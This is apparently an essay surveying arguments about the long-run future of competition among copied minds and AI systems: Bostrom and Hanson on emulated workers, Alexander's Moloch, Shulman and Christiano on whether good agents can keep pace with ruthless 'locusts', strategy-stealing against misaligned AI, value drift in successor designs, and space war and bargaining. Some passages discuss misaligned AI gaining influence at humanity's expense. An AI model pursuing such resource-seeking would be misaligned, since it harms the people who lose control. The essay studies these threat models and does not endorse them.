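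However, workers are much easier to audit when they can be copied. An employer can predict how a worker will perform by looking up how thousands of identical workers have performed in the same job. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects emulated people to show off less than we do, partly because they are poorer and know each other so well. So signalling gives us some reason to expect displays in such a world, but fewer than in ours, and no particular reason to expect them to be beautiful.

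### The mood of a copied worker

*Superintelligence* also made the all-work scenario more specific. The 2004 version barely covered how the workers would feel. In the chapter's economy, their owners could set their mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from the chapter, Bostrom (2014) concludes that it is a mistake to imagine ourselves in the workers' place. Investors would choose whichever mood produced the most output, so the workers' feelings would depend on which mood that was.

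When researchers ask people around the world how happy they are on a scale from 1 to 4, the average answer is 3.1. If moderate happiness has been useful to humans in so many times and occupations, it might be useful to our copies too. But Bostrom thinks this inference is weak, because moods that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit software doing office work. Cheerfulness may have been a signal of health and good connections. If that signal attracted friends, evolution could have made us more cheerful than efficient work requires. Happy workers might also be more prone to fanciful ideas and less focused on avoiding mistakes than anxious ones.

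Bostrom describes both extremes. In the bleak one, work feels like running up a steep treadmill, and the worker won't get a break until it dies decades later. In the other, the most productive state is "joyful eagerness", and workers who never fall ill spend their days in mountain palaces that take almost no resources to simulate. He says we don't know which is closer to the truth. The stakes are much higher than in his 2004 scenarios, which describe the loss of good things, because a world of suffering workers could be worse than an empty one. He therefore sees great value in making sure somebody could intervene if life turned out badly, and perhaps in giving the workers a way to end their own lives.

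The chapter also describes how digital workers could lose pleasure, pain or consciousness itself without a market in mental modules. They might stop feeling pleasure and pain because engineers find a better way to motivate them, such as an explicit utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. They might stop being conscious altogether, either because someone builds efficient AI from scratch or because emulations edit themselves, one improvement at a time, until little of the human design is left.

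### Hanson's economy of emulations

Hanson studied the same low-wage economy and was much more optimistic about it. In *The Age of Em*, he tries to describe it in detail by applying standard economics and social science to a single invention, the cheap emulation of human brains. He calls an emulated person an em. He assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that brains remain too poorly understood for engineers to make more than small adjustments to them.

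Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware by the time companies have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful adjustments. In his scenario, copies of the 1,000 or so most productive people do most of the work. He calls all the copies of one person a clan. The economy doubles every few weeks, and his comparison with earlier eras suggests that the whole period might last only a year or two. A typical em thinks a thousand times faster than we do, so it would experience that as one or two thousand years.

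An em works perhaps 12 hours of its subjective day. Much of the work falls to "spurs", copies that split off at the start of a working day and end or retire when their task is done, often after about an hour. Using spurs cuts the cost of labour by a factor of two or three, although the clan gives up whatever the spur would have learned. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as a part of their own life that they chose not to remember. If each spur is instead a separate person, most of the people in this world live for a few hours at most. An em that retires can run more slowly. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so one that slows down a thousandfold needs about a thousandth as much hardware.

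Hanson argues that these lives would be worth living, largely because comfort costs little in a simulation. A poor em needn't be hungry, exhausted, ill or dirty, and it can spend its leisure in surroundings more beautiful than anything a billionaire can buy today. Productive people also tend to be happier than others, and ems are copies of exceptionally productive people. He expects them to have a right to suicide in most cases. Low wages also reduce the temptation to enslave ems because, as he told Gizmodo, slavery earns owners little when free workers are paid barely more than subsistence. There would also be a great many ems, so a utilitarian who counts lives worth living should view their world favorably.

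He asks readers who dislike this future to think like parents considering whether to disown a child, and to first try to understand the child's life from the child's point of view. Foragers despised the ways of farmers, and farmers despised those of industrial society, but few of us wish our ancestors had prevented us from existing. The comparison is fair as long as the descendants are conscious and broadly content. It would not help with Bostrom's outsourcers, because they would not be conscious.

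On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan raised a good objection to Hanson's book. Employers who could copy anybody would choose about one person in eight million, so he expected them to pick the most robot-like people alive, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. In another post he added that such ems would hardly differ from ordinary AI, so it makes little sense to discuss their love lives and religion. Hanson relies on the traits of productive people today, who are more often married, religious and agreeable, but those traits might disappear under such severe selection. Caplan is therefore probably right that ems would have less of a private life than Hanson describes. They could still be perfectly happy, though, if work is all they want.

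The phrase "near subsistence" also covers a wide range of wages. In a 2016 post with the same title as the book, *The Age of Em*, a reviewer asked whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%. An em who earns four times the cost of its hardware has three-quarters of its income left after paying for that hardware. At 1% above subsistence, it has less than a hundredth left, and any habit that costs more will be hard to keep.

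Biological humans could no longer earn wages, but those who owned shares or land would quickly become rich. After a conversation reported on Econlib, Caplan and Hanson nearly agreed that humans would continue to live far above subsistence, while vastly more numerous machines earned only enough to subsist. Humans would then be outcompeted in Bostrom's milder sense, because their share of a quickly growing total would shrink. Keeping even that share would depend on the ems respecting their property. Hanson is hopeful because we rarely kill or rob our own retired people.

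Hanson's optimism about what ems would be like assumes that nobody can edit minds very much. Ems inherit their desires from evolution's "spaghetti code", as he put it to Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, so they keep most human wants even when these no longer serve a purpose. Employers might weaken an em's interest in art, sex or parenthood, but they couldn't neatly remove it.

This protection lasts only until someone understands the code or builds a competitive mind without it. Hanson expected that to take a long time. In a talk on the book, he said that AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field usually told him it had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in that time. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries in total. AI has since advanced far faster, and it now looks unlikely that emulations will do most of the work in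 the economy before AI can compete with them. The argument that human desires will survive because nobody can untangle them does not apply to AI systems, although the economics of copying applies to them equally well.

### Moloch

Alexander (2014) turned the worry about copied minds into a general principle in *Meditations on Moloch*, published that July, two years before Hanson's book. He used the name Moloch, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for whatever keeps a system going when everyone inside it would prefer something else.

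In what Alexander calls a multipolar trap, people compete for a prize, and one of them finds a way to improve their chances by giving up something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice do well, and the others copy them or disappear. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their chances are roughly what they were before, but they have lost the thing they gave up. Then someone finds something else to sacrifice. In one of his examples, rats reach an empty island with plenty of food and spend their free time on art. When the island fills up, a sect that gives up art to search for food loses slightly fewer members each generation, and eventually no rat makes art.

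Alexander lists fourteen traps, including arms races, cancer and cheap-labour factories. He thinks competition in ten of them is intense enough to eliminate anyone who holds out. In the other four, which include the slow reform of science and education, people are merely stuck with a bad arrangement. Some of the ten are less severe than the rats' island. Parents who both take jobs to afford a house near a good school give up time with their children, but not everything else they care about.

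He also asks why the world isn't already much worse, and finds four things that have slowed the race. He expects technology to weaken all of them.

| What slows the race | Alexander's example | How technology could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare resources | Rats on a nearly empty island can afford art | Minds that copy themselves fill the island at once |
| Physical limits | A slave owner has to let slaves eat and sleep | Drugs reduce these needs, and robots don't have them |
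| The need to please people | A coffee grower needs willing pickers and satisfied customers | Robots replace the pickers, who then have no money to spend as customers |
| Coordination | A government bans the harmful practice for everybody | Untraceable trade evades the ban, or a superintelligence is too strong to obey it |

Alexander's discussion of the Quiverfull movement, a group of Christians who aim for very large families, shows a limit on growth that copying could remove. The movement's writers calculate that if they are 2% of the population and have eight children per couple while everybody else has two, they will be a majority within three generations. The arithmetic is correct, since their numbers relative to everyone else's would quadruple each generation, but it assumes that the children stay in the movement. Alexander found a figure of 80% for the share of very religious children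 who leave the church as adults. If that applied here, only 1.6 of each couple's eight children would stay, and without converts the movement would shrink by a fifth per generation. An upload's copies would start with exactly its convictions, so a sect of uploads that believed in multiplying could grow as fast as its hardware allowed.

Alexander disagreed with Hanson in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014). He wrote that Malthusian competition, combined with the power to edit one's own mind and other people's, would necessarily eliminate everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies.

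Competition does not necessarily remove a value. It does so only if keeping the value makes an agent less competitive, rivals can do without it, and nobody can punish them for doing so. Joy would survive if joyful workers were the most productive, as Bostrom allows they might be. *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to treat people as completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. That could be true where kind people reward and punish one another, but wherever the last 5% is only a disadvantage, selection would remove it. Alexander saw no escape in the long run except a single power that cares about human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition.

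### Where consciousness comes in

Alexander calls consciousness the last thing competitors could sacrifice, after love, art and philosophy. This assumes that consciousness uses up resources and isn't needed to compete, which neither he nor Bostrom shows. Bostrom assumes that a faithful emulation of a brain would be conscious, and that a company or a single mental module probably would not be. To get from there to a world without conscious beings, he also needs to claim that some unconscious design can do everything a conscious mind can do, and that it can do so using fewer resources. He presents both claims as possibilities.

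In his evaluation, Hanson assumes that ems are conscious, since he counts them as creatures who can find their lives worth living. This is a natural assumption about a close copy of a human brain. It becomes harder to justify as designs move away from the brain, and by then minds would no longer be difficult to edit, which was his other main safeguard.

Alexander saw one faint hope that consciousness might return, in an economy of tiny, mindless agents. The agents might behave so predictably that their economy resembled a new kind of physics. Patterns in it might then copy themselves, evolve and eventually think, without knowing that their world consisted of trade. He warned that this half of the essay was "total crackpottery" and belonged in a science fiction story.

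Consciousness may come with any system that does what a human mind does, in which case competitors could get rid of it only by giving up abilities they need. But if it depends on some feature of brains that cheaper designs lack, it could vanish without anybody deciding to remove it. Customers pay for a worker's output, so a conscious worker and an unconscious one who produced the same work would earn the same wage, and employers would copy whichever cost even slightly less to run.

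## Can good agents copy ruthless ones? (2012–2019)

Agents who care about good things could wait until the competition ends before spending resources on them. The arguments so far assume that they don't wait. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman used this idea of waiting to answer Hanson's model of the race through space. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other at about the same time, in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible, and the places they settle contain much less welfare, or more misery than happiness. Later writers use "locust" for any agent that wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible.

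Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts. They would expand at close to full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start turning resources into worthwhile lives. If he is right, an equal split without waste would still be half as good as a universe held entirely by the Eudaimonians. If the Locusts are instead bound to take nearly everything, there is little anyone can do about it.

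### What a good purpose weighs

A self-replicating probe needs an AI to run it, star maps to navigate by, and enough technical knowledge to build factories and new probes wherever it lands. Shulman thought this might take many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to produce welfare at the end might add one part in a billion to that. They could describe the goal in full, or just direct the probe to obey orders that follow behind the frontier.

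The data would also be a small part of the probe's mass, next to its engines, fuel and shielding. Shulman therefore guessed that the extra instructions would slow it by about one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be behind by

10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 0.01 light-years

That is less than four days of travel at nearly the speed of light. A meteorite impact or an unlucky gap between stars could easily delay a probe by more than that.

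One reader asked what would happen if good values had no short description. Shulman replied that choosing the goal is a separate problem, but that a civilisation able to build such fast probes should be able to write its goal down. This seems right about storing the goal, but it leaves open whether the civilisation knows what it wants, and whether an AI billions of years later would interpret the instructions as intended.

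### Why an endless universe would reverse the result

Shulman pointed out that even a tiny speed penalty would be too much if unclaimed galaxies went on forever. An agent slower by one part in a trillion would fall a trillion light-years behind over a trillion trillion light-years.

Some geometry shows how the Locusts would win. Suppose the two civilisations start d light-years apart and launch at the same moment, and the Eudaimonians are slower by a small fraction ε. If we ignore the stretching of space, the places they reach first form a sphere around their home, with a diameter of about

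d / ε

If the civilisations are 10 light-years apart and the penalty is one in a trillion, the sphere is about ten trillion light-years across. The Locusts eventually surround it and take everything outside it. In an endless universe, the Eudaimonians' share would shrink towards zero, although they would keep an enormous territory.

In our universe, no settler could get near the far side of that sphere. Space is expanding, and the more distant a galaxy is, the faster it recedes from us, so settlers can reach only those within some billions of light-years. In a region with a radius of 10 billion light-years, the same formula gives these shares:

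| Eudaimonians' speed penalty | Their share of the region |
|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 49.96% |
| One in ten billion | 46% |
| One in a billion | 12.5% |
| One in a hundred million | about 0.01% |

Shulman's conclusion therefore holds for his own figure but would fail for one only a few thousand times larger, at least when the rivals start as close neighbours. Luck also affects the real contest. If accidents on the way make a difference of thousands of light-years, a lag of ten light-years hardly matters, and each galaxy goes to the luckier side. But ordinary luck could not make up for the delay if colonists tried to live well on the way. In the earlier example, colonists who kept half of their resources were about 2% slower, which would put them 200 million light-years behind after 10 billion light-years, so the Eudaimonians have to postpone nearly everything they care about.

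The expansion of space also stops the gap from widening later. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) describes a universe that is approaching a steady exponential expansion. If space expands at a constant rate H and settlers keep relaunching at speed v, then the distance they have covered after time t, measured on a map of today's universe, is

(v/H) × (1 − e^(−Ht))

This can never exceed v/H. Settlers who are one part in a trillion slower therefore lose one part in a trillion of their final reach.

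### Mutation and the last galaxies

Even if the delay at launch were small, the probes' goals could change along the way. Living things mutate in every generation, and a mutant Eudaimonian probe that stopped valuing happiness might outrun the others. Shulman replied that computers can store several copies of the same instructions and compare them. Suppose each copy of a given bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong by the next check. If the probe keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance of an error falls to about three in a trillion. With five copies, it's about one in a hundred thousand trillion. The extra copies add very little mass for the protection they give.

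His remaining argument was about using up resources to gain speed. A Locust outpost that had fallen behind the front might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up. It might also dismantle clusters of galaxies to make telescopes, then send what it learned to the leaders to help them go slightly faster. Early in the race, the Eudaimonians would do similar things whenever this increased the resources they could eventually use for good lives.

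These sacrifices gain less as the reachable universe fills up. When the frontier is halfway to its limit, seven-eighths of the volume still lies ahead. At 90% of the distance, 27% is left, and at 99% only 3%. The Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last galaxies, because there would be nowhere left to go, and Shulman expected them to cut back long before that. By then, as in Hanson's model, most settled space would lie far behind the front, where speed no longer matters.

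Hanson largely accepted the argument in a reply to Shulman's post. He agreed that whoever controls a large part of the frontier at the start can control a large part of whatever is left unburned at the end. They would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for other things only after it had fallen too far behind to affect the race. But he said this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another participant replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

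That answer depends on designers choosing to give their probes a purpose. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that anyone would choose a generous purpose when a plain replicator would be simpler to build and the designers would gain nothing personally from the purpose. Shulman thought politics would favour probes with a purpose. The first launch would require huge resources, and few people would support a plan to fill the universe with Locusts. Probes with a purpose could offer supporters benefits such as scientific information, a buffer against alien settlers, or resources sent home from nearby stars. This is a good reason to expect most launches to have some purpose, but it offers weaker protection against the one or two determined groups that Hanson thought might be enough to start a race.

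The sceptic also worried that the probes might be conscious and suffer when they ran out of energy. Shulman replied that a probe is mostly propulsion, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, so even very unhappy control software would matter little compared with what the Eudaimonians built later. The sceptic came to agree that he had probably been somewhat too pessimistic.

### Selection for patience

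In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano made the same argument without discussing spaceships. He argued that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has just as much reason to survive, gather resources and resist being conquered as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Both should do the same things now and differ only in what they do later. Christiano therefore disagreed with the common assumption that evolution rewards selfishness and will eventually strip away empathy.

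Christiano had to explain why history doesn't look like this. Animals follow drives that bring nearby, immediate benefits rather than planning towards distant goals, so animals with a drive to multiply become common, and animals with a drive to help strangers do not. Similarly, companies and charities that value growth for its own sake often find it easier to grow. People also can't pass on their values reliably. Children develop their own values, and a foundation has to hire new staff, who gradually shift it towards the views common among the people it can recruit. Christiano thought that machines able to plan and to choose their successors' values would remove both obstacles.

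In such a world, he argued, natural selection favours patience. Investors who can wait earn higher returns and end up with more of the wealth. People who care what politics will be like in a century will use their influence to shape it, while others try to win today. After a thousand years, the most influential people would be those whose predecessors had cared about events that far ahead. He therefore expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

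Christiano also thought that altruists might create most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of the world's resources. Self-interested people may make life good for themselves, but they have little reason to create large numbers of new people or to make sure those people enjoy their lives. He guessed that a compromise among all of humanity's long-term wishes might be ten times worse than a future shaped by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

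In *The Future of Darwinism* (2013, revised until 2017), the writer Brian Tomasik accepted that this argument makes it plausible that some altruism will survive. But he thought much of today's altruism comes from emotions that are by-products of our evolution, and that competition may eliminate those emotions. He expected powerful agents to keep cooperating because it benefits them. He was less sure that compassion would continue for those with nothing to offer in return, such as animals.

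Tomasik also doubted that patience would give altruists much advantage. Companies, armies and rich families plan shrewdly too, and he could not see how caring about the next million years would help anyone displace them. If selfish people expect to live for billions of years, they will care about the distant future as much as altruists do. Rich people with selfish aims will also invest in advanced AI and gain power from it. His best guess was that the mix of selfish and altruistic forces would stay roughly as it is among the powerful today. He admitted that this guess rested mainly on his distrust of clever theoretical arguments, because people can often construct them for opposite conclusions.

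A later critic made the same objection with a population model. In one example, patient altruists start as 1% of the population and patient fanatics as 0.2%, and everyone else is short-sighted. The altruists spread at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics at 1.8 and the rest at 1. The altruists' share climbs to about a fifth and then falls, because the fanatics overtake them. The critic conceded that no fanatical movement is likely to keep such an advantage forever. But the altruists are also unlikely to always spread faster than every fanatical movement. If Christiano is right that selection favors people who care about the far future, it favors them whether they want that future to be happy or horrible.

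### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applied the idea to a world that humans share with AI systems whose goals differ from ours. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy any rival's winning strategy and so compete on equal terms. The name comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move, since an extra piece never hurts, and then follow the second player's strategy.

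Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources, an AI with alien goals controls 1%, and the people are divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI does, each should end up with as much influence as the AI on average, and people as a whole should keep 99%. They don't have to know yet what they want in the long run, because energy, territory and money are useful for almost any purpose. They can first acquire what Christiano calls flexible influence and decide later how to use it.

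This argument implies that people can keep their share of the total, but the total could still shrink if both sides fought or raced. The argument also doesn't help anyone who starts with very little.

It also requires people to have AI systems that are as capable as their rivals' and that really work for them, so alignment has to be solved first. They must care about the long run too, because people who would rather enjoy their wealth now will have less influence later. Christiano suggested applying the assumption only to people's preferences about the distant future. He allowed that AI systems with other goals might still gain a one-time advantage if they care about the long run more than we do. A reader replied that even a one-time disadvantage could lose us much of the universe's potential value, especially if people would care more about the long run after thinking it over.

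People must also choose to compete. Christiano was particularly worried that they would hand their resources to a badly aligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This is worse than not competing, because it gives the rival side more resources.

The same reader raised a deeper difficulty about AI systems that defer to their users. Such a system might respect its user's mistakes as well as their wishes, and a rival could exploit those mistakes. It might also be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for the user to understand. Christiano answered that people would not have to give narrow orders, such as starting a car company. They could ask the AI to gain influence for them and leave them in control of that influence. The AI's judgement of which resources matter would then include everything the rival AI systems knew. The reader suspected Christiano of using a narrow idea of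 what users want when arguing that such an AI would be safe, and a broad one when arguing that it could compete. Christiano agreed that his wording had been confusing but did not think it hid an important problem. The dispute is about whether one system can be both obedient and highly capable, which the assumption so far presupposes.

### The price of faithful successors

Shulman and Christiano both assume that an agent can keep its goals with almost no effort while it grows, copies itself and designs better versions of itself. In 2022 a writer on an online forum challenged this assumption, accepting that a sophisticated agent could postpone its pleasures and copy a ruthless rival, but arguing that it must also make sure its successors share its values. A rival that would accept any successor in power can skip most of that work.

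Carlsmith lists the same advantage among the ways that strategy-stealing could fail. An agent that doesn't care what its descendants value doesn't need to use any resources to keep their values fixed.

The 2022 writer gave examples from human life. Some people donate to charity while they are young because they fear losing the wish to do so, and some religious people avoid learning things that might weaken their faith. Both protect their values at the risk of having less money or knowledge. Countries, by contrast, have sent out colonists and hired mercenaries who later turned against them, yet some of those colonies became extremely influential, and through them so did their founding countries.

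Error correction only partly answers this challenge. It can keep a file identical for a billion years, but the writer argued that modern AI systems don't store their values in a separate file. An engineer who kept a component labelled "goals" unchanged might still find that the redesigned system pursued different goals. To be sure of a new design, its makers would have to study how it behaves, and bolder competitors can move ahead in the meantime.

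Agents with no loyalty to their own values would not necessarily win either, because a lineage that changed completely at every step would hardly count as winning. The writer expected competition to favour a middle level of loyalty. If so, no AI could stay devoted to human values through a long series of drastic redesigns and remain fully competitive. The writer put the chance that competition would keep shaping values indefinitely at 30% or more, but thought it might also do some good by working against single-minded machines with pointless goals, since they too would have to guard those goals. The writer guessed that a future run by the changeable agents that remained might be a tenth as good as one in which humans stayed in control.

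The effort needed to keep successors faithful depends on how much they differ from their makers. Shulman's probes could be exact copies. If technology has stopped improving, as Hanson assumed, the Eudaimonians can test one design thoroughly at home and then reproduce it unchanged. While technology is still improving quickly, each generation brings unfamiliar designs, and agents that check them even slightly less could gain an advantage that compounds quickly. The waiting strategy is therefore much safer for a civilisation that has finished inventing before it leaves home than for one that is still redesigning itself.

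The writer also speculated that new resources favour reckless agents. Far from the frontier, growth is limited and a careful agent loses little, but on the frontier, agents that grab resources quickly can multiply. The Eudaimonians would therefore face the strongest pressure on their values at the frontier, where they need to keep up with the Locusts.

### Can the winners keep what they win?

The Eudaimonians also need to defend their territory. If a Locust fleet can take a galaxy from them as soon as they start building pleasant worlds, they will have to keep putting resources into weapons and may never be able to relax. Shulman's argument therefore works best under defence dominance, a state of technology in which holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them.

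Distance gives defenders a large advantage. The AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy, and Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarised his analysis in 2026. If the attackers lived in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, they could combine the power of many stars into a laser strong enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But they would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable, but they would have almost no chance of hitting habitats that kept changing course at random.

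Missiles could correct their aim on the way, but they travel more slowly than light. One launched from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light would arrive about 278,000 years after the light from its launch. At 99%, the gap falls to about 25,000 years. Defenders could deflect the missile without destroying it. A sideways push of one metre per second, a year before impact, would move it more than 31,000 kilometres off course, unless it had enough fuel to steer back. Invasion ships would have to brake for thousands of years before arriving, and the braking would be highly visible. Wiblin concluded that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that wars would waste little of the universe.

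His conclusion applies to mature civilisations that have prepared for war. A young one with everything on a few planets would be an easy target, and a newly founded Eudaimonian colony might be in that position. Preparing for attack can also reduce the energy a civilisation collects. The most efficient way to use a star may be to surround it with huge collectors, which can't dodge an attack. If the Eudaimonians have to scatter into billions of moving habitats instead, they lose whatever extra energy the collectors would have given them, even if nobody ever attacks.

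The distances could also be far shorter. Millidge assumes that each galaxy belongs to a single civilisation, but Shulman's two civilisations might start 10 light-years apart and settle neighbouring stars. Over that distance, an attacker's information about its target would be about 20 years old when the attack arrives, instead of 5 million, and the target would get about 13 months' warning of a missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light. Defence might still take fewer resources than attack, but it would lose much of the advantage that makes wars between galaxies look hopeless. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, studied rivals much farther apart and found that each one's expansion still ends at a boundary with the other. If a rival is already visible when a civilisation sets out, a higher limit on expansion speed helps only up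 to a point.

In 2025 a commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space combat favours the defender at about 80%. On that view, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The second figure follows from the first only if locusts would destroy almost everything when combat doesn't favour the defender and almost nothing when it does. Both numbers are judgements that no existing measurement can settle. Carlsmith was surprised how often people told him they were confident that defence would win.

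The same commenter set aside attacks that destroy resources without capturing them. The most extreme would be vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The commenter guessed there was about a 40% chance that some agent in our universe could trigger it. Defences against conquest that take few resources would not help the Eudaimonians against a rival willing to trigger vacuum decay.

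The expansion of the universe will eventually end most of these conflicts. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, it will separate each group of galaxies held together by gravity from all the others, leaving each as an "island universe". The philosopher Toby Ord examined these limits on what we can observe and affect in a 2021 paper. Once the groups lose contact, the Eudaimonians will no longer need to defend themselves against Locusts in other groups. But Andromeda and the Milky Way belong to the same group, so their inhabitants will remain within reach of each other.

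## War between powers that cannot trust each other (2018–2026)

Civilisations that stay within reach of each other for billions of years have plenty of time to go to war. A war could destroy valuable life much faster than displacement would. The rivals might wipe each other out, or kill billions of bystanders, even if every rival started with good values.

Phil Torres argued in a 2018 essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, that settling space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. The essay summarises a paper in the journal *Futures* and draws on *Dark Skies*, a book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney published in 2020.

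### Strangers with weapons

Torres first argues that space settlers would drift apart. People on different planets or in rotating habitats would live under different conditions, and natural selection would slowly turn them into different species. They would change much faster if they redesigned their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and governments would diverge too. Eventually some groups might be unable to talk to one another. They might even doubt that the others were conscious, and then see little wrong in killing them.

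Such neighbours would find it hard to trust each other. If one builds defences, the other can't tell whether they are part of a plan to attack, so it arms too. This confirms the first one's fears. Scholars of international relations call this spiral the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even between neighbours who both want peace.

Within a country, the usual solution is a government strong enough to punish attackers, which the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes called Leviathan. Torres thinks distance makes such a government impossible in space. Even the planet Gliese 581 d, which is close by astronomical standards, is about 20 light-years away. A call for help from there would take 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship sent in response at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive about 80 years later.

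Neighbours without a common government can still threaten to retaliate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. Torres doubts that this would work among billions of species, because a victim might not know who attacked it. Defences have also often lagged behind new weapons, so an attacker might hope to destroy its victim before the victim could retaliate. A civilisation that suspected a neighbour might later turn hostile would then have a reason to strike first.

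*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions that restates the *Futures* paper as numbered premises, covers two more possible sources of peace. Democracies rarely fight each other, and countries that trade have something to lose from war. Torres replied that nothing guarantees the colonies will be democratic or trade with one another. The paper therefore calls every second of delay in settling space "immensely desirable".

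The blogger pointed out that these premises show only that nobody could guarantee peace, not that war is likely. He also thought isolation might make war less likely, since colonies 200 light-years apart that share no resources have little to fight about. This is reasonable for settlers who stay where they are, but much less so for settlers like Hanson's, who all want the next empty star.

Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, places Torres and Deudney among a growing number of writers who think space settlement could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, though he takes no side himself.

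### The reply in the same journal

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), the astronomer Milan Cirkovic called Torres's picture "largely flawed". One of his reasons is that humans fight because natural selection made our ancestors aggressive, territorial and partial to their kin. He expects minds that run as software to lose these drives, since they could copy themselves easily and would have no genes to pass on.

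This is his weakest argument. Selection acts on anything that copies itself with variations, including software. Fear alone can also create a security dilemma, and a calm, unaggressive agent can have good reason to be afraid. Cirkovic himself relies on selection later in the reply, when he writes that absurd goals would become rare because an agent that only wanted to make spaceships would easily defeat one that only wanted to make paperclips. The same reasoning implies that a locust would defeat anyone with gentler aims.

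He is more convincing about distance. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system, and years or decades between neighbouring stars. He compares the longer delays to those in ancient empires, and people who lived much longer than we do would find them easier to bear. The delays become as hopeless as Torres suggests only across a whole galaxy or between galaxies. Torres's argument is therefore a poor reason to stay away from Mars, but it still applies to the far future, when most of the resources in the universe would be at stake.

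Cirkovic also expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage. Even if settlers had claimed 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended, and taking one of those would be easier than invading a neighbour. Defenders who were losing could destroy whatever the invaders had come for. He also considered weapons that could destroy a galaxy, and calculated that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns would release.

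However, an attacker can kill everyone in a galaxy without moving its stars, and some attackers would not want plunder. Torres imagines a colony that comes to believe it should end all suffering by killing every creature that can suffer. Cirkovic thinks fanatics would need fewer resources to spread their ideas by radio than by invasion, much as televangelists have replaced crusaders. That may be true of fanatics who want converts, but spreading ideas would not achieve the aim of a colony that wants to kill everyone.

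His last two objections are to the advice to stay at home. Technology will probably produce very different kinds of minds on Earth too, where rivals are much easier to reach. If diversity leads to war, Torres would have to suppress it here as well, a conclusion Cirkovic finds repugnant. Staying at home would also leave the galaxy to any other species that wanted it and make Earth an easy target, though Torres had assumed that there are no such species.

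Cirkovic accepts Torres's premise that settlers would diverge, and his own point about delays supports another, that no government could respond in time across the largest civilisations. But it doesn't follow that the settlers would fight. If both sides expect a war to be ruinous, they have a strong reason to make a deal first.

### Why rational rivals fight at all

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight instead of reaching an agreement. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should always be some agreement that both would prefer. Scholars had often explained war by the lack of a world government to prevent it, but Fearon replied that this shows only that states are free to fight.

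Suppose two powers are fighting over a prize, and the favoured one has a probability p of winning all of it. War costs the favoured side a fraction a of the prize, and its rival a fraction b. On average, the favoured side gets p − a from fighting and its rival gets 1 − p − b. Both therefore prefer peace if the favoured side's share lies between

p − a and p + b

If the favoured side has a 60% chance of winning and war costs each side 10% of the prize, it can expect 50% from a war. Its rival can expect 30%, so it should be willing to let the favoured side have up to 70%. Any share between 50% and 70% is better for both than fighting. Changing the numbers can shrink this range or remove it:

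| Situation | Least the favoured side will accept | Most its rival will let it have | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree on the 60%, and war costs each side 10% | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| The same, but war costs each side only 1% | 59% | 61% | 2 points |
| The favoured side thinks it would win 80% of the time, and its rival thinks it would win 60% | 70% | 50% | None |
| The favoured side wins 75% of the time if it attacks first, and 50% if its rival does | 65% | 60% | None |

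The formula includes only the fighters' own losses. Fearon deliberately set aside wars in which leaders take the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. A superintelligent power that fought with expendable machines and kept backups of everything it cared about might be in a similar position to those leaders. It would have a narrow range, as in the second row, even if the war killed billions of bystanders.

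The two sides must also be able to divide the prize, and they must not be risk-seeking. Fearon thought that states could usually get around indivisible prizes by paying each other, taking turns or drawing lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. The assumption about risk may be less likely to hold for artificial agents. An agent that wants as many resources as possible should prefer a certain 60% share to a 60% chance of everything, because war destroys resources. But an agent whose goal requires the whole universe gets nothing from a 60% share, so it would prefer to fight.

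### Secrets and bluffs

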